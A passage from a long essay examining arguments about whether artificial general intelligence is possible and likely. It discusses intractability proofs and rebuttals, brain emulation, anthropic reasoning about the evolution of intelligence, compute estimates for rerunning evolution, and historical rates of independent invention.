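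The gap is easier to see when we consider how low a standard Dr. Ingenia has to meet. A program that always replies "Could you say more?" sounds human at a small but steady share of the points in real conversations, far more often than a random string of letters would. It therefore passes the formal test for human conversation, unless such points become vanishingly rare as conversations get longer, yet it is obviously not AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if an easy version of the task is hopeless, the real one must be too, so they need even this low standard to be out of reach.

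Guerzhoy also disputes that the idealised task is easier than the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made it easier in some ways but did not prove that they hadn't made it harder in others. For instance, Dr. Ingenia can learn only from examples in the formal problem, while real engineers can question people, use explanations in textbooks, and let a system practise on tasks with checkable answers. Such extra information can make learning much easier. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can efficiently identify a finite-state machine, a very simple kind of algorithm, if it can choose its own test inputs and receives counterexamples to its wrong guesses. Two years later Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning such machines from random examples alone is as hard as breaking some standard encryption methods.

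### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

These objections do not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not say that it is. He considers how someone might repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions. One obstacle is that nobody has defined human behaviour mathematically. Another is that human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, human chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that a learner can use.

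The most promising repair relies on people's ability to follow a great many algorithms with pen and paper. Someone could compute a cryptographic hash by hand, scrambling a message so thoroughly that the result looks random. If the hash is secure, no fast method could learn to predict the results from examples of messages and their hashes. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the examples include the person's written working. If they leave it out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key. Programmers have also probably written code for any algorithm this complex that people actually carry out, and the training data could include that code. People cannot learn a hash function from messages and results either. They learn it by reading the rule, so a machine that needed to do the same would still be at human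 level.

A problem can also be hard in the worst case without being hard in typical cases. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima study the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that predicts the data about as well as possible. They prove that a version of this task is hard on average exactly when NP problems are hard on average. Nobody knows whether NP problems are hard on average, and nobody has ruled out that they are easy on average even if P is not equal to NP. In practice, many problems have turned out easier than the worst case suggests. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the good consequences of P = NP while encryption stays secure.

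When a learning problem is easy, engineers have usually found a suitable inductive bias for it. The no-free-lunch theorems show why some bias is necessary. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for six. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, any guess about an unseen input is right half the time. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better on unseen inputs than any other.

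But real problems are not random draws from all possible rules. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, which succeeded on ImageNet. It applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner carries over to the others. This bias suits photographs but would help little if someone shuffled the pixels.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges calls the Ingenia theorem a counting argument, like the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise because almost all possible sequences are useless. Gyges reports the paper's figure of about 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, roughly the number you get from choosing between two options every second. Gyges replies that almost all of these situations are nonsense and that the sensible ones resemble each other. A phone's autocorrect does much better than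 chance without checking every possibility.

That is a good reply to the figure, but not to the proof, which does not depend on counting. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, the data have a very simple structure, because a short program produces the right answers, but finding that program is still hard. For the reply to work against the proof, human behaviour must have structure that some practical learning method can exploit. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases for AGI, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved this.

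### What van Rooij and Guest have said since

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, treat the theorem as established and write that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They do not explain why human behaviour should be among the hard distributions, the step that Guerzhoy disputes.

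They also argue from existing models of the mind. Researchers have found that formal models of abilities such as reasoning, planning and communication are either tractable but narrow, or general but intractable. This is good evidence that cognitive scientists do not yet understand these abilities, but weaker evidence about AI. People reason and talk in real time, so a model that implies this would take longer than the age of the universe must be wrong about what people compute. Engineers can also train a network without a correct model of the ability it acquires.

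Van Rooij and other researchers have applied the same kind of proof to cognitive science itself. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes their imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who knows something about a cognitive system's behaviour and inner workings and wants to infer the processes that explain the behaviour. Her task is NP-hard if the explanation's length is limited and uncomputable if it isn't. This holds even when the system she studies is tractable.

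Van Rooij and colleagues think cognitive science can still progress slowly through careful theoretical work, but that nobody can automate this work. In Radboud University's announcement of the 2026 article, van Rooij says that researchers can't treat AI as a "cheat code". But if NP-hardness allows slow progress in explaining minds, it should also allow slow progress in building them. Van Rooij and Guest could answer that both projects will always remain incomplete. That may be true, but an incomplete imitation of a person could still match people in most cognitive work.

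### The prediction that performance cannot scale up

Van Rooij and colleagues predict from the theorem that AI systems may seem human in simple situations or undemanding tests, but that the resources needed to train a human-like system become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They conclude that any system engineers build will be a "decoy" that makes errors in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build the abilities separately and then combine them, because if both steps were tractable, together they would be a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

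The theorem supports less than this, even without Guerzhoy's objection. It concerns how a method performs as n grows without limit, so no finished system tested at one level of complexity can violate it. It also does not give the size at which learning becomes impractical. A running time of 2^(n^0.1) steps eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but is only about 16 steps when n is a million. Encryption relies on problems that are hard in practice, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding from such considerations that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. But the theorem alone does not show that AGI is hard in practice.

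The prediction is still testable. Suppose training a system to handle situations of a certain size takes 1,000 units of computing. If the computing required grows with the cube of the size, it rises to 8,000 units when the size doubles and 64,000 when it doubles again. If it grows exponentially, the same two doublings raise it to a million units and then a trillion. Researchers could measure this growth using increasingly long conversations or projects. It would count against the prediction if performance held up through several doublings while the computing used for training rose only moderately. The prediction would gain support if systems did well on short tasks but fell towards chance on long ones, however much computing power developers added.

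The testers would have to choose the situations and the scoring in advance. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". They have some grounds for suspicion. In one study, for example, abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models turned out to depend on the researchers' choice of metric. But if they treat every success as a sign of a bad test, no result could count against the prediction.

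Being human-like is also different from being at human level. In AI-by-Learning, a behaviour is correct only if a person might show it, so a brilliant chess move that no human player would make is an error. Some of the AI-created proofs that mathematicians were discussing in 2026 would also be errors. A system could fail every test of imitation and still be AGI under a definition based on performance. For AGI, the more relevant evidence is how well systems do on long and unfamiliar tasks, including tasks they do differently from people.

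### Certainty and likelihood

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs a tractable procedure that provably finds it. They conclude from the Ingenia theorem that nobody can provide one. Guerzhoy disputes that conclusion but agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

A claim that AGI is likely does not need a proof. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve SAT problems with many thousands of variables. They usually cannot prove in advance that a program will finish in time, but they expect it to because it has done so on similar problems. Such an expectation can be wrong, especially when a new problem differs from the old ones, and AGI may differ from anything engineers have built. We can assess the expectation by looking at the track record and at how similar the problems are. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*,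 thinks that if a human-level language system ever appears, it will probably appear before anyone has proved that it is possible.

The theorem should therefore change an estimate of findability only slightly. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but, under standard assumptions, hard to learn from examples. A proof that human behaviour is one of these functions would matter much more, because it would bring the chance of reaching AGI by imitating people close to zero. Other methods, such as practice on tasks with checkable answers, might still work.

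Guerzhoy also challenges the view that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language, since a physical process on Earth produced people, who have it. He argues that either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. There are other possibilities, because P versus NP is about general methods for problems of every size, while the process on Earth had to succeed only once, on what may have been an easy case. Van Rooij and colleagues could add that their theorem does not apply to evolution, which did not learn from examples of human behaviour. But if a process that the theorem does not cover produced general intelligence once, engineers may also be able to use one.

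## The human brain and its evolution as evidence

The brain and its evolution are often cited together in arguments for AGI, but they support different claims. The brain is an instance of general intelligence, so it is evidence that a solution exists. Evolution produced the brain through a search without a designer, which may also be evidence that a solution can be found.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), made a short argument out of each. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "before long" he means within centuries. His emulation argument has three premises:

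1. The brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. An emulated brain would be AI.

His evolutionary argument has two:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long.

Both arguments conclude that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people from creating intelligent systems even though they are able to. Chalmers mentions lack of interest, active prevention (perhaps by legal or military means), and disasters such as nuclear war. He does not count everything that could prevent AI as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that AI will come unless something prevents it. If researchers could never find the right algorithms, for example, people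 would lack the ability to create AI, so one of the premises would be false and there would be no defeater involved.

Chalmers's conclusion is therefore a form of conditional inevitability. Defeaters are ways for the effort to stop, the third factor in the product, while the premises have to establish that AI is findable. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could fall on either side, as an obstacle to using an ability or as a sign that people never had it. This matters for the evolutionary argument because repeating evolution might take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

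### Emulating a brain

The second premise of the emulation argument is the least certain. Chalmers gives two reasons for it. The first is that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes (the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle), but this shows only that a suitable program exists. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. This does bear on whether people can find the program, but it extrapolates from past progress.

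An emulation needs a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, a model of how each neuron responds and changes, and a computer fast enough to run them. The computer looks like the easiest part. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give a figure of 1.2 million calculations per second for an electrically realistic model of one neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so modeling all of them would take about 10^17 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022. A more detailed model that divides each neuron into many compartments would need at least a thousand times more computation.

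The map and the model are further off. In 2024 a research consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Wiring alone is also not enough to simulate a brain. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons in 1986, but they could not simulate the worm from the diagram alone, because it did not show how strong each connection was or how it changed with experience.

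Emulation has an advantage over most routes to AGI because nobody would need to understand intelligence first. If the copy were accurate enough, the philosophical breakthrough that Deutsch thinks is missing would be unnecessary. Researchers can also measure their progress by how much of a brain they have mapped and how well their models predict recordings from living neurons. These advantages are a reason to think that AGI can be found eventually, but not that it is near. Chalmers himself had the impression that most neuroscientists found forecasts based on emulation too optimistic.

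### From brains to software

A common objection to using the brain as evidence for AGI is that brains are living tissue, while AGI would presumably be software. Strictly speaking, the existence of brains proves only that brains are possible, so concluding that software can have general intelligence requires another premise.

The usual premise is functional equivalence, the idea that intelligent behaviour depends on how the brain's parts respond to one another, not on what they are made of. Suppose a surgeon replaced one of your neurons with a chip that always sent the signals the neuron would have sent. The rest of your brain would work as before, and your behaviour would not change. If the surgeon replaced all 86 billion neurons this way, you would still behave the same. If each chip runs an ordinary program, a single large program could do the work of all of them.

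Someone who rejects this conclusion has to explain what neurons do that no chip could. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that such processes would still be physical, so people might build an artificial system that used them. That system would be AI, though not software in the usual sense. A nonphysical mind that intervenes in the brain would be a more serious obstacle. Chalmers sees little evidence for one but does not consider the question entirely settled.

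Other critics, including the philosopher John Searle, argue that a perfect imitation of a brain might still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

The replacement argument supports the existence of one kind of program, a copy of a brain. It gives no reason to think that a very different program, such as a neural network trained on text, could have the same abilities. Evidence for that has to come from studying such programs.

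### From evolution to engineers

The evolutionary argument is appealing because evolution has no foresight. People can plan, so it seems they should be able to reach the same result much faster. Chalmers lists several objections, including that evolution may have needed "an enormous amount of luck". Shulman and Bostrom examine that possibility in detail.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success shows that intelligence is not extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find it by some method. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers would repeat the evolutionary process on fast computers by letting a population of programs vary and keeping the ones that perform best. Both versions assume that producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.

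The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that whatever is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this relies on optimism about engineers, which needs separate evidence. Someone with enough of that optimism wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind evolution could not. Unlike engineers, evolution could also test every design in a real physical world without anyone having to supply the resources.

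### Why every observer's planet has intelligence

Human intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on the only planet we have examined closely. Shulman and Bostrom show why by comparing two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence develops on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

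In both scenarios, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because evidence is visible only where there are observers. Similarly, if a lottery survey goes only to winners, everyone who replies will have won, whatever the odds were.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should think of yourself as someone picked at random from your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also treat your own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

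Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room is among the first ten.

Under SSA, heads and tails were equally likely before you learned your room number. The chance of being in the first ten rooms is 1 after heads but 1 in 100 after tails, so the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 1/100), or about 99%. Under SIA, tails started out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, which cancels this, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

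The same rules apply to planets. Suppose you give even odds to two hypotheses, that intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 planets with life and that it evolves on 1 in 10^1000. The table shows how those odds should change given that intelligence evolved on your planet.

| | 1 in 10 planets | 1 in 10^1000 planets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA: share of observers whose planet produced intelligence | 100% | 100% |
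| SSA: final probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA: relative number of observers | 10^999 | 1 |
| SIA: final probability | almost 1 | about 1 in 10^999 |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you learn nothing from the existence of human intelligence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, while under the self-indication assumption (SIA) you become almost certain that it is easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should gladly bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false.

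The SSA result assumes a universe large enough to contain observers under both hypotheses. If there were only 10^24 planets with life, there would almost certainly be no observers under the second hypothesis, so the existence of any observers would be strong evidence against it. But many cosmologists think the universe is far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite.

Both rules have problems. Under SIA, almost no biological evidence is needed to reach very strong conclusions about biology. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like them should be certain of it. Under SSA, the answer depends on the choice of reference class. In the coin story, the probability of heads stays at one half if the class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms.

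Even under SIA, our observations favour an intermediate difficulty for the evolution of intelligence rather than the easiest possible one. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's history, fewer observers would find themselves, as we do, on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce them. If intelligence were very common, other civilisations might have reached Earth before humans could evolve. An intermediate difficulty still implies odds far better than 1 in 10^1000.

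A forecast about engineering probably shouldn't depend on which of these rules is right. Someone who doesn't want to rely on SIA can look for facts about evolution that the selection effect doesn't explain.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Under SSA, the selection effect guarantees that every trait needed for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any such trait evolved twice or in another line of animals. Traits that our ancestors didn't need are therefore ordinary evidence. For example, suppose you think echolocation is equally likely to exist on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

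Complex cognition also evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The line leading to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

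It is therefore unlikely that evolving learning, memory and tool use from the first nervous systems was extremely hard. If it had been, we should expect to find these abilities only in our own lineage. Anyone who thought this stage might have been extremely hard should now assign that possibility much less probability, and should think it somewhat more likely that intelligence as a whole is non-hard.

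But other difficulties remain possible. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same distant ancestor, so if the first neurons required extraordinary luck, they all benefited from it. They may also have inherited something less visible that required luck. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and control genes that a common ancestor already had. Octopus or crow intelligence may also not be extendable to the human level, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks.

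The largest gap is between these animals and people, since no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence. This is only weak evidence that the last stage of evolving such intelligence was hard, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans may have done this by becoming the dominant tool-users and driving other species to extinction.

### What the timing of evolution reveals

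The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that the time humans took to evolve is within a factor of about two of the time the Earth is likely to stay habitable, though there was no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as weak evidence that life evolves into intelligence at a low rate, and suggests that this may hold under both narrow and broad definitions of intelligence.

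Carter's explanation became the "hard steps" model. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change that would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing one such step within time t is roughly proportional to t, and the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete every step before the end of their habitable period T, the share that had already finished by time t is therefore

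(t/T)^n

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into Earth's habitable period of about 5.6 billion years. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if human evolution required seven hard steps, only about 21% of planets that completed them would have done so this early. With 20 steps the share falls to about 1%, and with 100 steps to less than one in a billion. The timing therefore mostly rules out a path that required dozens of hard steps.

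Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. Hanson explains why by imagining people who must pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, where the locks would take from 0.01 to 100 hours each on average. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average. A single step in the last 6 million years could therefore have been hard enough to make human intelligence extremely rare.

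*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and humans. People usually infer that these steps were improbable because each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also have outcompeted later ones, or changed the environment so much that nothing could repeat the step. For example, early life eventually added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

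Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because the Earth became suitable for them late. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 9% of the Earth's history. They present this explanation as a testable alternative to the hard steps model, not a refutation of it, and they do not claim that the evolution of humans was inevitable.

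In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) defends a revised model that accepts some of these delays. In the original model, the last of n steps happens on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, so if humans appeared 80% of the way through, the best estimate is four steps. If the model includes 1.5 billion years when the Earth was changing and no further step could occur, the estimate falls to two or three. Watson suggests that these steps were oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the traits that distinguish humans from their close relatives. He thinks the evolution of these human traits was unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years.

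Engineers don't have to repeat most of these steps. For example, they can use electricity without first evolving photosynthesis. The dispute therefore matters for AGI mainly where it concerns brains. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as one of the great bottlenecks. If this was the hard step on the way to humans, AI developers have an advantage over evolution, because they can train their systems on language people have already produced. If the hard step was instead some unknown feature of the brain's design, engineers may still have to find it.

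### The cost of rerunning evolution

Suppose that evolving human intelligence was non-hard. The argument from evolutionary algorithms then needs enough computing power to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this by counting neurons, because the expensive part of the simulation would be running each creature's brain to see how well it performs. There are about 10^19 insects in the world. Giving each of them a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons makes 10^24, and they multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. They then suppose that engineers want to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running a billion times faster than nature. With a very simple model of a neuron that needs 1,000 calculations per second, the computer would have to perform

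10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations per second

for a whole year, or about 3 × 10^44 calculations in total. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 calculations per second for different neuron models, although the costs they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10^34.

Ajeya Cotra made a lower estimate in a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Her "evolution anchor" assumes that all the relevant animal brains together perform about 10^25 calculations per second. That comes to about 10^41 calculations over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared.

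Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists the training of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates about 3 × 10^26 for the largest runs of 2026. Companies often keep these figures secret, so some runs may be larger. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that data centres drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts, the output of one to five large nuclear reactors, could support runs of up to 3 × 10^29.

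| | Total calculations |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| Data centre of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neuron model | 3 × 10^44 |

Cotra's figure of 10^41 calculations is about 200 trillion times the computing used for Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold each year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, they would reach it in about 20 years. With the growth of 3.5 times a year in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, they would take about 26 years. But neither trend can continue that far without huge gains in energy efficiency. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that chips perform 10^12 calculations per joule in 2026. At that efficiency, a run of 10^41 calculations would use as much energy as humanity now uses in more than 100 million years.

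Engineers could probably do much better than a full rerun of evolution. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but write that for all anyone knows the number could be 5, 10 or 25. A reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure down to 10^29, which the data centres in the table could handle, but a reduction of 5 would leave it far beyond them.

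Starting from a later stage of evolution would also save computation. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, suggests beginning with a digital equivalent of simple multicellular organisms, which leaves less for evolution to discover but requires designers to make more assumptions. Ordinary machine learning starts later still and skips evolution almost entirely. If a brain performs about 10^15 calculations per second, a common estimate, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years, and Grok 4's training used some 500 times as many. That comparison overstates the machine's advantage in computation, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Hannun argues that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution rather than within a person's lifetime.

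The estimates could also be too low. They leave out the computation needed to simulate the creatures' environment, and they assume that one attempt is enough. If intelligence evolved on only 1 in 1,000 planets like the Earth, engineers would need about 1,000 attempts on average, which raises Cotra's figure to 10^44. Under Hard Intelligence, the search would need more computation than is physically possible. Even a large enough computer could produce only digital insects if the designers chose the wrong environment or the wrong test of success.

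An upper bound on the computation needed would still be much more informative than proof that AGI is possible. AGI could be possible but take a search of 10^1000 calculations to find. If 10^41 calculations are enough, the true requirement lies between what developers have already tried and 10^41. There are about 14 tenfold steps between Grok 4 and Cotra's figure of 10^41. Someone who knew only this and thought each step equally likely to be the one that succeeds would give the first tenfold increase in computing about a 7% chance of being enough, and the chance for the next step would rise with each failure. The hazard rate would then be well above zero long before anyone could rerun evolution. But this holds only if evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

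## Whether possible technologies have usually been built

The history of technology offers another way to judge how strongly AGI's possibility suggests that it will arrive. The existence of a solution is a good sign if people have built nearly everything that was possible and useful, but a weak one if they have left many such things unbuilt.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that technology could provide, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He also gives a weaker version, in which people obtain most of these capabilities in the long run. The summary in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* is stronger than either version, because it omits "important" and "basic" and covers every capability that physics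 allows.

The condition is about science and technology as a whole, not work on any one capability, so the conjecture is more than the empty claim that people will get whatever they never stop trying to get. If every country permanently banned AI research but kept developing medicines, aircraft and power stations, the condition would still hold. The conjecture would then be false if the ban kept some important capability out of reach forever. Bostrom accepts that it could fail in this way, and adds that it could also fail if physics permits some technology that is too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort.

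He expects neither failure, because neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve in other fields, until a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. How you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, it eventually fills the box. The comparison assumes that no part of the box is blocked, as it would be by a permanent ban or by a problem that never gets easier however much neighbouring fields advance.

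A more serious weakness is that hardly any observation could count against the conjecture. It has no deadline, so a defender can reply that anything still unbuilt will come later. It is equally consistent with AGI in 2030 and AGI in the year 12000. Even unlimited time does not guarantee that a technology will be built if the chance of building it each year falls quickly enough. The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so it could come true without AGI if biologically enhanced people could do everything that AGI would do.

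### The determinist case

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bolder claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

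Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same thing independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same method of smelting aluminium. Societies with no contact have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

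Barnett and colleagues also argue that governments fail when they try to suppress technologies that offer large advantages. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing, Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, and the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but none of these restrictions held for long.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the evidence from isolated societies. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but Drago points out that the peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. Similarly, wheelbarrows became common in Europe only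 in the Middle Ages, thousands of years after Europeans first had wheels.

Drago's other examples are inventions that people lost. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for predicting the movements of the sky, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. For nearly two thousand years, builders did not know how to make Roman concrete.

A determinist can answer that carts, gears and durable concrete are common today, so they were only delayed. This supports the claim that useful technologies arrive eventually, but not that they arrive in a fixed order or soon after they become possible. A delay of several centuries would make any prediction of AGI by 2040 false. But delays that long are much less likely now, because millions of researchers read one another's work and companies search systematically for anything they can sell.

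### How often people invent the same thing

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Kelly (2010) reports that the cases date from 1420 to 1901, and that five people claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any particular inventor.

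The sociologist Robert Merton had studied about 260 cases of multiple discovery by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Applying this to AGI assumes that AGI is findable and that the effort to find it is continuing, which is most of what an inference from the existence of AGI solutions to the likelihood of AGI has to establish.

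A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person or team does not give a rate, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers looked through. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies that a researcher had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to publication on any one project. In structural biology, where researchers submit nearly all the protein structures they work out to one database, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful patent applications from a similar period.

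These low rates imply that when a scientist abandons an idea, often nobody else publishes it for a long time. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). With a yearly chance of 10%, it drops to 12%. Clancy thinks a yearly chance of about 10% is plausible for ideas that people can see are important, since those attract far more researchers. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

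In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter found a much higher rate for famous inventions. He examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list of historically important ones. In 105 cases (55%), more than one person had worked on the invention or described a version that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases (38%), more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that separate teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's lower figures are probably a better guide, because he chose his inventions without regard to how many inventors they had.

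AGI is about as obvious a target as an invention can be, so the relevant rate is the one for important inventions. AGI is unlikely to depend on one gifted researcher or one company. If a leading developer gave up, others would probably build it, provided that it is possible.

### The inventions nobody made

All these figures are biased because they include only things that somebody made. The inference depends on the share of possible technologies that people end up building, but counts of multiple invention measure the share of successful inventions that had more than one inventor.

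In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated the difference by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 264 apples have two or more people reaching for them, 368 have one, and 368 have none. Someone who saw only the 632 apples that people touched would find that 42% had more than one person reaching for them. That is close to Potter's 38%, even though more than a third of all the apples remain untouched.

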